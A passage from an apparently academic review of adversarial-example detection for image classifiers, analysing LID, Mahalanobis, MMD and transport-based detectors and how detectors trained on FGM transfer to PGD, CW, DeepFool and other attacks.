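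Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation is just as certain to move an image off the data manifold, so leaving the manifold can't be what makes an image adversarial. A detector that flagged every image off the manifold would also flag grainy photographs, which is a good reason to train a detector on clean images with added noise, as Ma and colleagues did.

Ma and colleagues use the manifold picture to explain why LID should rise. A clean image $x$ lies on a surface $S$, so its LID is the dimension of $S$. Its adversarial version $x'$ probably lies just off $S$. They argue that if nearly all the neighbours of $x'$ came from $S$, it would probably not be adversarial, so some must come from other surfaces. The neighbours of $x'$ therefore spread in more directions than those of $x$. This is not a proof, and the step about neighbours is weak in pixel space, where a tiny perturbation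 hardly changes which images are nearby. That step is more plausible in the later layers, where the attack has moved the features towards another class.

LID also rises when an image merely sits away from the data, and a simple case shows by how much. Let $x'$ sit at height $d$ above a flat $m$-dimensional sheet that the data fill evenly. The share of data within distance $r$ is then proportional to $(r^2-d^2)^{m/2}$, and the definition of LID gives

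$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = m\,\frac{r^2}{r^2-d^2}.$$

If the neighbours are ten times as far away as the sheet, the LID is only 1% above $m$. If they are only 1.1 times as far away as the sheet, it is nearly six times $m$. A small perturbation would therefore barely change the LID in pixel space, where the neighbours are distant, but it could raise the LID in a layer where the network has amplified the perturbation. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that LID separated CW images from clean ones only in later layers.

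### A bound on how differently a network treats two images

Karkar and colleagues proved a result about networks trained with their penalty on transport cost. Take two input images $a_0$ and $b_0$, and let $r_m(a_m)$ and $r_m(b_m)$ be the steps they take at block $m$. Let $X$ be the region that contains the clean images. With the constants grouped together, their Theorem 3 is

$$\|r_m(a_m)-r_m(b_m)\| \le K_0 + \|a_0-b_0\| + C\|a_0-b_0\|^{\eta} + K_1\left(\mathrm{dist}(a_0,X)+\mathrm{dist}(b_0,X)\right).$$

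$K_0$ covers the error from approximating an ideal continuous flow with a finite number of blocks, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The last term is zero for two clean images. If one image lies outside $X$, the limit loosens in proportion to that image's distance from $X$. The steps for clean images that start close together must therefore be fairly similar, while the steps for an abnormal image can differ more.

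It doesn't have to use that room, because the theorem gives only an upper limit. The extra room is also small for a small perturbation. An adversarial image is never farther from $X$ than from its clean original, so the last term is at most $K_1$ times the length of the perturbation. If all the constants were small, the network would process the two images almost identically and the attack would probably fail. So a successful attack on a confident classifier suggests that some of the constants are large, but the theorem doesn't give their values.

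The assumptions are strong too. $X$ has to be convex, so an equal blend of any two clean images, such as a frog and a lorry, would also count as clean. $X$ also has to be open, so every clean image can change slightly in any direction and stay in $X$. This contradicts the manifold argument, in which the data lie on a surface with no thickness and nearly every change leads off it. The theorem also assumes that the transformed data fill a similar convex region, that the ideal flow is smooth, and that training comes close to that flow. It does not cover ordinary networks trained without the penalty.

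Karkar and colleagues also illustrate the idea with a nine-block network and two rings of points, one for each class. Without the penalty, some out-of-distribution points ended up close to the clean points of one class. With the penalty, the clean points moved more similarly to one another, and the out-of-distribution points stood out more. They do not claim that the penalty makes the network harder to fool.

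### Statistical tests on sets of images

The most direct evidence that adversarial inputs follow a different distribution comes from Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They first argue that if adversarial images followed the distribution that the classifier had learned, the classifier would label them correctly, which it doesn't. But a difference between groups doesn't make each member of a group out of distribution. The clean test images that a classifier gets wrong also differ, as a group, from the training images.

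Their measurements are more informative. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$, by looking for a function whose average differs as much as possible between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\big(\bar f_A - \bar f_B\big),$$

where $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the averages of $f$ over the two sets.

The family $\mathcal F$ contains smooth functions built from a Gaussian kernel. Even two clean sets give a value above zero, so Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate what chance alone would produce. They rejected the hypothesis that both sets came from the same distribution when the p-value fell below 0.05. They ran the test 200 times at each set size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs rejected the hypothesis. On clean data, about 5% of runs rejected it, as expected at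 that threshold.

Of their three datasets, only the MNIST digits are images. DREBIN describes Android apps, some of them malware, and MicroRNA contains five measurements from each of 3,966 blood serum samples, some from people with breast cancer. The table gives the smallest set size at which the test confidently detected each attack.

| Attack | MNIST | DREBIN | MicroRNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
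| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier (SVM) | 10 | 10 | no result |
| Attack on a decision tree | missed even at 500 | 50 | 50 |

Some of these attacks were easy to detect. The FGSM step on MNIST was 0.275, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. DREBIN's features can only be 0 or 1, and FGSM produces values in between, so a much simpler check would have detected the attack. But the attack on the MNIST decision tree changed only about one pixel per image and did not raise the MMD, which was 0.100 compared with 0.105 for clean test digits.

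Harmless changes to the digits also affected the MMD, so the test is sensitive to pixel changes whatever their cause. Mirroring the digits gave an MMD of 0.306 and blurring them gave 1.021, compared with 0.281 for FGSM with a step of 0.07 and 0.603 for FGSM with a step of 0.275.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the altered digits with one class at a time. According to their table, comparing them with clean digits of their original class brought both JSMA and the decision-tree attack down to 50 images. An operator knows only the class that the classifier predicts, and with that grouping neither result improved. (Their text has the two groupings the other way round.)

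Detecting a set of adversarial images is much easier than detecting a single one, because individual variation averages out. Suppose an attack raises a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation. On single images, the AUROC is about 64%, and the detector catches 13% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The average score over 50 independent images has a standard deviation about seven times smaller, so the same rise equals 3.5 of these smaller standard deviations. The detector then catches 97% of adversarial sets at the same false alarm rate.

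This works only if the set is full of attacks, as it was in these experiments. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a set of 50 contains 0.05 attacks on average. Even when the test rejects a set, it can't identify which images were altered. Grosse and colleagues tried the kernel test and several simple outlier methods on single inputs, but many of these could not handle high-dimensional data. They instead retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, so detection again depends on the attack used in training.

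Carlini and Wagner reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test failed to detect a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, even with sets of 10,000 images. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) takes the opposite position in its title, and *USAD* (2026, "uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection") continues this line of work.

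### Adversarial images that stay on the manifold

The manifold argument is hard to check on photographs because nobody has a formula for the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) avoided this problem by making a dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. Because they had the program that draws the images, they could search for the valid image closest to any perturbed one.

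They attacked the letters with PGD, using a budget of 0.3 per pixel value. The valid image closest to each attacked image was almost always the original, so the perturbation had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold of valid images. They saw the same on handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours. The search on the printed letters kept the font and letter fixed, so it could have missed a closer image elsewhere on the manifold. The results are still good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, at least for simple images and a budget ten times the usual 0.03.

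Stutz and colleagues then looked for adversarial images that don't leave. They used a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of a given class, and let the attack change that list instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big), \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3.$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss and $y$ is the true class, which must remain the most probable class of the new image. The changes look like edits rather than noise. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. Such images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images, but they existed in all four datasets, one of which contained photographs of faces.

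On-manifold adversarial images behave like the classifier's mistakes on clean test images. When Stutz and colleagues trained the classifier on more images, the test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed, except in networks trained on adversarial images. An on-manifold adversarial image could have been in the test set, so an OOD detector is correct to accept it, and no score based on distance from clean data should be able to catch it reliably.

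It is less clear how much on-manifold adversarial images matter for detection in practice. The decoders only approximate the manifold for everything except the printed letters, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic. On-manifold changes also tend to be larger in pixels, so many would exceed the small budget that defines an adversarial image in most detector tests. These images show that adversarial images are not always out of distribution, but they poorly represent what FGSM, PGD or CW produce. Five years later, Karkar and colleagues still call it a common observation that adversarial images lie off the manifold.

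### How small the shift is

Changing each of 3,072 values by at most 0.03 moves an image by a straight-line distance of at most

$$0.03\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 1.66.$$

FGSM reaches this maximum when it changes every value by the full amount. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 55.4, so the maximum is about 3% of that distance.

One can also compare the attack limit on each value with the gap between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) did this for four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measuring the distance between two images by their largest difference in any single value. In CIFAR-10, every test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. (The 1.66 is a different kind of distance and can't be compared with these figures.) The margin was narrower for house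 numbers, where the smallest gap between training images of different classes was 0.094 after they removed three duplicated or very noisy examples.

After an attack within the limit, a CIFAR-10 test image is therefore still at least 0.189 away from every training image of another class, and at most 0.031 from its own original. In pixel space, it remains far from the class that the classifier assigns it to. The large change happens inside the network, which is a reason to look for it in the hidden layers.

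Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is correct on every clean image and on every perturbation of it up to $r$. Such a classifier would not need an adversarial detector for attacks of that size, but building it would require knowing every possible image of each class, and the nearest training image is a poor substitute. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts that the classes are separated but points out that an image can still be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class.

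Whether adversarial images are out of distribution depends on the gap between adversarial and clean images, not the gap between classes. In pixel space, this gap is at most the size of the perturbation. If clean images formed an infinitely thin surface, even a tiny gap would be enough under the OpenOOD v1.5 definition, because the region just off the surface would contain nearly all the adversarial images and no clean ones. Real photographs contain grain and compression errors, which give the surface some thickness. Whether an attack leaves the distribution then depends on whether its perturbation is larger than this natural variation or has a different pattern.

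### What clean images can teach a detector

A detector for unseen attacks would ideally learn only what clean images look like and flag everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. Their detector is trained on clean images alone, then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share $\alpha$ of the inputs is OOD. They call detection learnable for a family of distributions if, given enough clean images, some training procedure gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every distribution in the family and every $\alpha$.

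Overlap makes this impossible. Suppose that 10% of clean images and 10% of OOD images fall in a region where nothing tells them apart, and that the detector sorts everything else perfectly. Accepting the whole region gives an error of $0.1\alpha$, and flagging it gives $0.1(1-\alpha)$. If one input in 100 is OOD, accepting costs 0.1% and flagging 9.9%. If 99 in 100 are OOD, the costs swap. The best choice depends on $\alpha$, about which clean training images contain no information. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable family must satisfy:

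$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\mathrm{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\mathrm{out}}(h).$$

$R^{\mathrm{in}}$ is the error on clean images, $R^{\mathrm{out}}$ is the error on OOD images, $R^\alpha$ is the error on the mixture, and $h$ ranges over the available detectors. In the example, the right-hand side is zero because a detector that accepts every image makes no errors on clean images, and one that flags every image makes none on OOD images. The left-hand side is 5% at $\alpha = 0.5$.

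Detection can be unlearnable even when the clean and OOD distributions don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its images, and nothing in the set shows whether a gap belongs to clean images the detector hasn't seen or to OOD ones. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, detection without overlap is still not learnable for detectors whose complexity is limited in the way that normally guarantees learning from labelled examples. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives a similar result for AUROC. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Strictly, 8-bit images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-10 images, $256^{3072}$, has about 7,400 digits.

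*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that a lack of overlap between clean and OOD images does not make detection learnable, even with no limit on the detector's complexity. But if every OOD image is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible clean image, a detector can simply accept only the images that lie within $\tau$ of some training image. This rule never accepts an OOD image, and with enough training data it accepts nearly all clean ones.

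Small perturbations make this rule useless in pixel space. An adversarial image differs from its clean original by at most 0.031 per value, so $\tau$ would have to be smaller than that. Hardly any new clean photographs would then pass, because each would need a training photograph within 8 brightness steps of it at all 3,072 values. The necessary gap might exist in a network's features, where Garov and Chaudhuri say ordinary OOD data often separate from clean data.

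These theorems apply only partly to unseen attacks. Fang and colleagues' OOD inputs belong to unknown classes, while an altered image of a panda still shows a panda, but the mathematics would be the same if one treated "attacked" as the unknown class. A bigger difference is that a detector trained on FGM has already seen some abnormal images, which helps to the extent that the new attack resembles FGM. Attacks are also a much narrower family than all possible distributions, since each adversarial image lies close to a clean one and fools a particular classifier. Detection could therefore still be possible across attacks, even when a theorem rules it out across all distributions.

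If the family includes on-manifold attacks, however, the overlap result applies. A single overlapping distribution violates the condition, so no procedure that trains only on clean images can approach the best achievable error on every attack and every $\alpha$. Such a procedure could still reach an AUROC of 99% on CW.

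## Experiments that train a detector on the fast gradient method and test it on other attacks

The learnability theorems concern detectors trained only on clean images. Most adversarial detectors are also trained on one attack, usually FGM, and only experiments can show how much this helps against other attacks. The most informative experiments train the same detector twice, once on FGM and once on the attack used to test it. If both versions do badly, the detector's scores carry little usable information about that attack. If only the FGM version does badly, the scores do carry that information, but the detector learned from FGM to use it wrongly.

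### Small losses on most attacks

In 2018, Ma and colleagues ran this comparison on a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, using LID and the two older scores, kernel density and dropout uncertainty. In each pair of AUROCs below, the first is for a detector trained on the attack in the column heading, and the second is for one trained on FGM.

| Detector | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
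| Kernel density | 64.92 | 68.38 / 69.15 | 98.70 / 89.71 | 85.77 / 85.72 | 91.35 / 91.22 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 70.53 | 81.60 / 81.67 | 97.32 / 2.65 | 87.36 / 86.79 | 91.39 / 91.27 |
| LID | 82.38 | 82.51 / 82.30 | 99.78 / 91.61 | 95.87 / 89.93 | 98.94 / 93.32 |

Apart from one severe failure, the losses are modest. LID trained on FGM reached 93.32% on CW (which Ma and colleagues call Opt), 5.6 points below LID trained on CW but 11 points above the FGM-trained detector's result on FGM itself. A detector can learn which way the scores move even when it is trained on an attack that is hard to detect.

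In these experiments, the size of a perturbation was a poor predictor of how easily it was detected. FGM moved CIFAR-10 images by an average straight-line distance of 2.74 and CW by only 0.37, yet all three detectors, though trained on FGM, detected CW more easily than FGM. BIM-a moved images about as little as CW did (0.48), but LID detected it no better than FGM.

The near-identical pairs for kernel density and dropout uncertainty are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. Each method gives one number per image. A logistic regression on one number can only keep the order of the images or reverse it, and AUROC depends only on that order. For these two scores, the transfer test therefore checks only whether training on FGM gives the regression coefficient the correct sign.

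One exception is kernel density on BIM-b, which falls from 98.70% to 89.71%. Changing the learned weight can only keep or reverse the order of the scores, and neither would produce this drop, so something else must have changed between the two experiments. Ma and colleagues mention that they scaled the test attack data to fit the training data. This is routine if they applied the training set's scaling to every test image. If they scaled each test set by its own range, the detector benefited from statistics of many attack images at once, which an operator judging a single image would not have. A single linear scaling of all the test images would still leave the order of one score unchanged, so it could explain the kernel density figure only if clean and adversarial images were scaled differently. LID is more sensitive to scaling, because rescaling its 26 numbers changes their relative weight.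 Its transfer results may be somewhat too good, but no study has tested this.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test later that year with the Mahalanobis detector, on two kinds of network and three datasets. These are their AUROCs for a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, in the same format:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 99.69 | 96.28 / 95.38 | 88.51 / 71.86 | 82.23 / 77.53 |
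| Mahalanobis | 99.94 | 99.57 / 98.91 | 91.57 / 78.06 | 95.84 / 93.90 |

Across all six combinations of network and dataset, training the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM lowered its score by at most 1.8 points on BIM and 5.4 on CW. Larger drops occurred only on DeepFool with ResNets, where the score fell by 13.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.5 on house numbers. On a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block), the DeepFool results on CIFAR-10 were practically unchanged.

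The Mahalanobis detector transferred most easily to BIM, as expected, since BIM repeats the FGSM step. LID was less reliable. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, its score on BIM fell from 96.89% to 55.82%, close to chance, while its score on CW fell by less than four points. Attacks with similar algorithms evidently do not always produce similar LID values.

### Scores that come out reversed

The 2.65% for dropout uncertainty on BIM-b is far below chance because the score separates BIM-b images from unattacked ones almost perfectly but ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Reversing the order would give 97.35%, almost the same as the 97.32% that dropout uncertainty reached when trained on BIM-b.

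The detector learned from FGM that high uncertainty is suspicious, while BIM-b images tend to be less uncertain than clean ones, probably, as Ma and colleagues suggest, because they lie well past the decision boundary. A two-class example with invented numbers shows how going that far can take uncertainty below the clean level. Let $m$ be the logit of the true class minus that of its rival, so that the probability of the true class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Dropout makes $m$ vary from run to run, and for small variations

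$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta m.$$

Suppose a clean image has $m = 4$, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.018. One gradient step takes the image just across the boundary, to $m = -1$, and the factor rises to 0.197. If the attack continues to $m = -10$, the factor drops to 0.00005, nearly 400 times smaller than the clean value. The content of a clean photograph limits how confident the network is about it, but BIM-b can push confidence past that limit because it keeps raising the loss after the image has crossed the boundary.

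The two versions of BIM differ only in when they stop. BIM-a stops at the first misclassification, while BIM-b continues past it. The detector trained on FGM scored 81.67% on BIM-a and 2.65% on BIM-b. This is good evidence that the extra steps cause the reversal, although Ma and colleagues did not measure uncertainty step by step.

The reversal also occurs on several networks. Lee and colleagues combined kernel density with the highest class probability and trained on FGSM. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with BIM, the combination had an AUROC of 3.10% with a DenseNet and 16.16% with a ResNet. Reversing the detector's scores would give 96.90% and 83.84%, close to the 96.80% and 82.28% from training on BIM. Long, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, combined kernel density with dropout uncertainty on VGG19 and got 2.73% on PGD and 6.99% on AutoAttack.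 All of these reversals involve attacks that take many gradient steps, but such attacks don't always cause one. On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues' combination stayed above chance on BIM, with AUROCs of 67% and 69%.

A defender can't just flip the score, because the right direction depends on the attack. In Ma and colleagues' test, flipping dropout uncertainty would improve detection of BIM-b but lower the result from 81.67% to 18.33% on BIM-a and from 91.27% to 8.73% on CW. A defender who knew which attack to expect could train the detector on it instead. Flagging images with either unusually high or unusually low uncertainty would handle both kinds of attack, but the defender would have to split the tolerable false alarms between the two ends. None of these studies tried this with dropout uncertainty.

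### Missing information and misplaced boundaries

An AUROC near 50%, or an accuracy near 50% on a balanced test set, is harder to interpret than one near zero. It can mean either that the features contain no information about the new attack or that the detector's boundary is in the wrong place. To distinguish the two, we can use results from Karkar and colleagues (2023), who trained three detectors on FGM with a budget of 0.03 and tested them on seven other attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, again with the detector trained on the attack itself first and the one trained on FGM second.

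| Attack | Transport | Mahalanobis | Natural scene statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 94.10 / 89.32 | 82.08 / 77.34 | 94.28 / 92.08 |
| BIM | 97.54 / 96.02 | 86.78 / 77.24 | 95.04 / 93.88 |
| AutoAttack | 88.88 / 85.10 | 80.46 / 72.12 | 88.78 / 51.82 |
| DeepFool | 99.98 / 91.02 | 91.50 / 80.12 | 99.78 / 51.40 |
| CW | 98.04 / 93.18 | 85.58 / 79.92 | 93.86 / 50.84 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.94 / 93.00 | 85.50 / 79.70 | 99.68 / 52.12 |
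| Boundary | 96.56 / 90.92 | 80.20 / 79.32 | 92.10 / 59.88 |

The detector based on natural scene statistics is the clearest case. On CW it has 93.86% accuracy when trained on CW and 50.84% when trained on FGM. The measurements of the image are identical in both experiments, so they must contain the information needed to detect CW. Training on FGM simply produced a boundary that doesn't use it. (The 93.86% varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, but the same test on CIFAR-100 gave a steadier 90.7% and 51.0%.)

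A detector trained on CW catches 99.9% of the CW images that fooled the CIFAR-10 network. When trained on FGM, it catches only 8.76% of them, while flagging 5.4% of clean images. The FGM-trained detector therefore barely distinguishes CW images from clean ones, but it is not reversed, since it still flags CW images slightly more often.

One plausible cause is the size of the changes. FGM moves nearly every pixel value by 0.03, which should distort the pixel statistics strongly, so training on it may have put the detector's cut-offs beyond anything that CW produces. CW images would then still get more abnormal scores than clean ones, and a lower threshold would catch many of them. If CW shifts the statistics in another direction, no threshold would help. The detector's AUROC on CW would distinguish these two explanations, but Karkar and colleagues report AUROC only for the other two detectors,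 so neither is confirmed. The detector's result on AutoAttack is harder to explain, because that ensemble includes variants of APGD, which it detects well. Karkar and colleagues generated the AutoAttack images with different software from the rest, which may or may not have affected the result.

Lee and colleagues' results include an example of missing information. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, their combination of kernel density and highest class probability had an AUROC of 55.93% on CW when trained on CW, and 56.30% when trained on FGSM. The training attack hardly mattered because the regression could do only slightly better than guessing with those two scores.

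The transport detector scored above 85% on every unseen attack in the CIFAR-10 table, well above the Mahalanobis detector. It already had most of that lead on seen attacks. Averaged over the seven attacks, training on FGM instead of the attack used in the test lowered the transport detector's score by 5.2 points and the Mahalanobis detector's by 6.6. On CIFAR-100, both dropped 18.9 points on CW.

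The comparison is reversed under AUROC, where the Mahalanobis detector appears to transfer better. On CIFAR-10 and CW, the transport detector's AUROC fell from 98.77% to 88.84%, and the Mahalanobis detector's fell from 88.33% to 81.59%. (These figures come from the general random forest alone, without the separate forests for each predicted class.) There is good evidence that the transport detector is more accurate in this set-up, but only weak evidence that its performance drops less when the attack changes.

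Long and colleagues designed their dynamically stable system (DSS) to lose less performance on attacks it wasn't trained on. DSS computes the gradient of the loss for the class the classifier predicts, then erases the 3% of pixel values with the lowest gradient. A second network, trained to fill holes in images, replaces the erased values using the surrounding pixels. DSS repeats these steps several times and records how far the pixels and the classifier's logits have moved from their original values. Clean and randomly noisy images tend to change little, whereas adversarial images change more. A logistic regression combines the distances into one score.

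Long and colleagues support the design with stability theory, but the argument assumes much of what it needs to show. They define a correction that exactly cancels the disturbance for a clean image, then assume that the repair network supplies it, and that it pulls adversarial images towards their original label. The measurements are the stronger evidence. With VGG19 and CIFAR-10, they trained on FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and tested on five other attacks:

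| Detector trained on FGSM | PGD | CW | DeepFool | Square | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 94.3 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 91.1 |
| LID | 82.7 | 87.6 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 86.6 | 78.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 29.8 | 89.3 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 29.5 | 59.3 |
| DSS, logit distances only | 95.6 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| DSS, pixel distances only | 79.6 | 80.2 | 54.6 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 73.7 |
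| DSS, both | 94.4 | 91.2 | 75.3 | 87.8 | 94.2 | 88.6 |

Adding pixel distances to the logit distances made DSS worse on average, and on DeepFool it cut the AUROC from 88.5% to 75.3%. But when DSS was trained on DeepFool itself, it reached 95.2% with both kinds of distance. Long and colleagues also found that pixel distances detect FGSM better than logit distances do, while logit distances are better for the other five attacks. A regression trained on FGSM would therefore tend to give more weight to the pixel distances, which are nearly useless against DeepFool. This is the same mistake as in the invented example of two layer scores, where the weights suit FGM but add noise on another attack.

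Feature squeezing does as well as the best version of DSS, although it dates from 2018 and is much simpler. It may transfer well because it learns so little from FGSM. Its premise, that simplifying an image changes the classifier's output more when the image is adversarial, held for all five attacks. Long and colleagues reached a higher average, 95.5%, by combining the logit distances with feature squeezing and a third method. But they list no other combination, and if they chose this one after seeing the transfer results, the figure is optimistic.

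### The conflict over the Mahalanobis detector

The three studies that tested the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 after training it on FGM got very different results for attacks that take many gradient steps. The detector was nearly perfect in one study, mediocre in another, and much worse than guessing in the third.

| | Lee and colleagues | Karkar and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
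| Test attack | BIM | BIM | PGD |
| Result, trained on FGM | 98.91% AUROC | 77.24% accuracy | 29.83% AUROC |
| Result, trained on the test attack | 99.57% AUROC | 86.78% accuracy | 99.54% AUROC |
| Network | ResNet, 34 layers | ResNet, 110 layers | VGG19 |
| FGM step | 0.25, on the scale of the network's inputs | 0.03 | 0.031 |
| Final classifier | logistic regression | random forests | logistic regression |
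| Images for training the detector | 10% of the test set | 90% | 80% |
| Noisy copies in training | yes | no | yes |
| Failed attacks | left out, according to Karkar and colleagues | included | left out |

The change of metric explains little of the gap between Lee and Karkar. If clean and adversarial scores were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 98.91% would correspond to an accuracy of about 95% at the best threshold, 18 points above the reported accuracy of 77.24%. For CW, both papers report AUROC, and Lee's is higher, at 93.90% against 81.59% in Karkar.

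Attacks that failed to fool the network explain even less. Karkar and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 21.46% for this detector. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 77.24%, so it caught about 76% of all BIM images. It caught 78.66% of the BIM images that fooled the network, so leaving out the failed attacks would raise its accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

The network looks like a much better candidate, because Karkar and colleagues' results for this detector vary widely between networks. Trained on FGM and tested on BIM, it had an accuracy of 93.16% with a ResNeXt (a relative of ResNet) on CIFAR-100, but 77.02% with a wide ResNet on TinyImageNet. The datasets also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect. In a cleaner comparison, retraining the same 110-layer ResNet on the same images with the transport penalty raised the detector's accuracy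 on BIM from 77.2% to 84.9%, so how a network was trained can account for several points.

The number of layers that feed the detector could also contribute. Karkar and colleagues take one Mahalanobis score per stage, a group of blocks with the same dimensions, which gives five scores on their CIFAR-100 network. Lee and colleagues describe taking one at the end of every residual block. If they meant individual blocks rather than stages, their detector used considerably more scores. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since Karkar and colleagues tried all the pre-processing steps of the original paper and kept the best result.

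Long and colleagues' 29.83% is a different kind of failure. Their Mahalanobis detector reached 99.54% when trained on PGD, so its layer scores contain almost everything needed to detect PGD, but the regression trained on FGSM combined them badly. Inverting that regression's output would give only about 70%, which suggests that it gave some layers suitable weights and others harmful ones.

The choice of PGD over BIM is probably not the cause. PGD differs from BIM mainly in starting from a random point, and in Karkar and colleagues' test the Mahalanobis detector did almost equally well on BIM and on APGD, a PGD variant (77.24% and 77.34%). The fast gradient steps were also nearly the same size in Karkar as in Long. Lee and colleagues' step was probably about twice as large as those two. Their figure of 0.25 is eight times the others, but networks usually receive standardised pixel values. Standardising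 CIFAR-10 typically means dividing by 0.2 to 0.25, which would make the step about 0.05 or 0.06 in ordinary pixel values.

One conjecture connects this result with the reversed uncertainty scores. A single FGSM step may leave an image between classes in the last layers, far from every class mean. Many PGD steps may move it closer to the wrong class's mean than many clean images are to their own. A regression that learned from FGSM to rely on the last layers would then rate PGD images as unusually normal. Lee and colleagues' larger step could have shifted the weight to earlier layers, where FGSM and BIM perturbations of similar size should have similar effects. The conjecture fits the fact that BIM reversed Lee and colleagues' combination of kernel density and class probability but not their Mahalanobis detector. It doesn't explain why Karkar and colleagues saw no reversal with a small step,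 unless their random forests or their network made the difference. Refitting the detector on one network with several step sizes and comparing the layer weights could test it, but none of the three papers did so.

The three studies agree much more closely on DeepFool and CW. The detector trained on FGM has AUROCs of 78.06% (Lee), 82.25% (Karkar) and 76.05% (Long) on DeepFool, and 93.90%, 81.59% and 89.34% on CW. Long and colleagues' version even did slightly better on CW after training on FGSM than after training on CW itself (87.00%). The studies therefore disagree mainly on the attacks most similar to FGM, where one would have expected transfer to be most reliable. A defender who fits a Mahalanobis detector to FGM should test it on PGD with the network in question, since a good result on another network may not carry over.

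### A training penalty that helps on seen attacks and hurts on unseen ones

*A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks* (2020) proposed penalising transport cost during training to help classifiers generalise to new images. Karkar and colleagues also used this penalty to make adversarial images easier to detect. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised the transport detector's accuracy on seen attacks by an average of 1.5 points and the Mahalanobis detector's by 8.3.

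On unseen attacks, the same penalty badly damaged the transport detector. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after training on FGM:

| Attack | Transport, without penalty | Transport, with penalty | Mahalanobis, without penalty | Mahalanobis, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 89.3 | 92.8 | 77.3 | 87.9 |
| BIM | 96.0 | 98.8 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| AutoAttack | 85.1 | 84.2 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| DeepFool | 91.0 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
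| CW | 93.2 | 75.2 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 93.0 | 76.8 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Boundary | 90.9 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 81.4 |

With the penalty, the transport detector becomes more accurate on the two variants of FGM, but its accuracy falls by 15 to 18 points on DeepFool, CW, HopSkipJump and Boundary. It does worse than the Mahalanobis detector on all four. The features still contain the information needed for detection, since a transport detector trained on CW has an accuracy of 98% on the penalised network. The problem is again where training on FGM places the detector's decision boundary.

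Karkar and colleagues attribute this to the penalty reducing the variance of the features on the seen attack. A random forest places its cut-offs between the clean and adversarial examples it has seen. If both groups are compact and far apart, many cut-offs separate them equally well, and the training data gives no reason to choose one that would also catch weaker attacks. CW images could then fall in the gap, on the clean side of the cut-off. This would also explain the gains on BIM and APGD, whose images should lie near the FGM group. They did not test this explanation directly, which they could have done by moving the cut-offs or by training on FGM images with several step sizes.

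The effect also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered the transport detector's score by 20 points on the Boundary attack and 9 on DeepFool, while the Mahalanobis detector improved on three attacks and got worse on four. On TinyImageNet, the penalty barely changed the transport detector's results.

Reverse cross-entropy, an older training method, had a similar but stronger effect. Pang and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to make adversarial images easier to detect. It encourages the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes it doesn't predict. With a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, the transport detector had an accuracy of 89.4% on CW when trained on CW, but only 60.5% when trained on FGM. The detector trained on FGM still reached 93.6% on BIM, so testing only on variants of FGM would not have revealed the drop.

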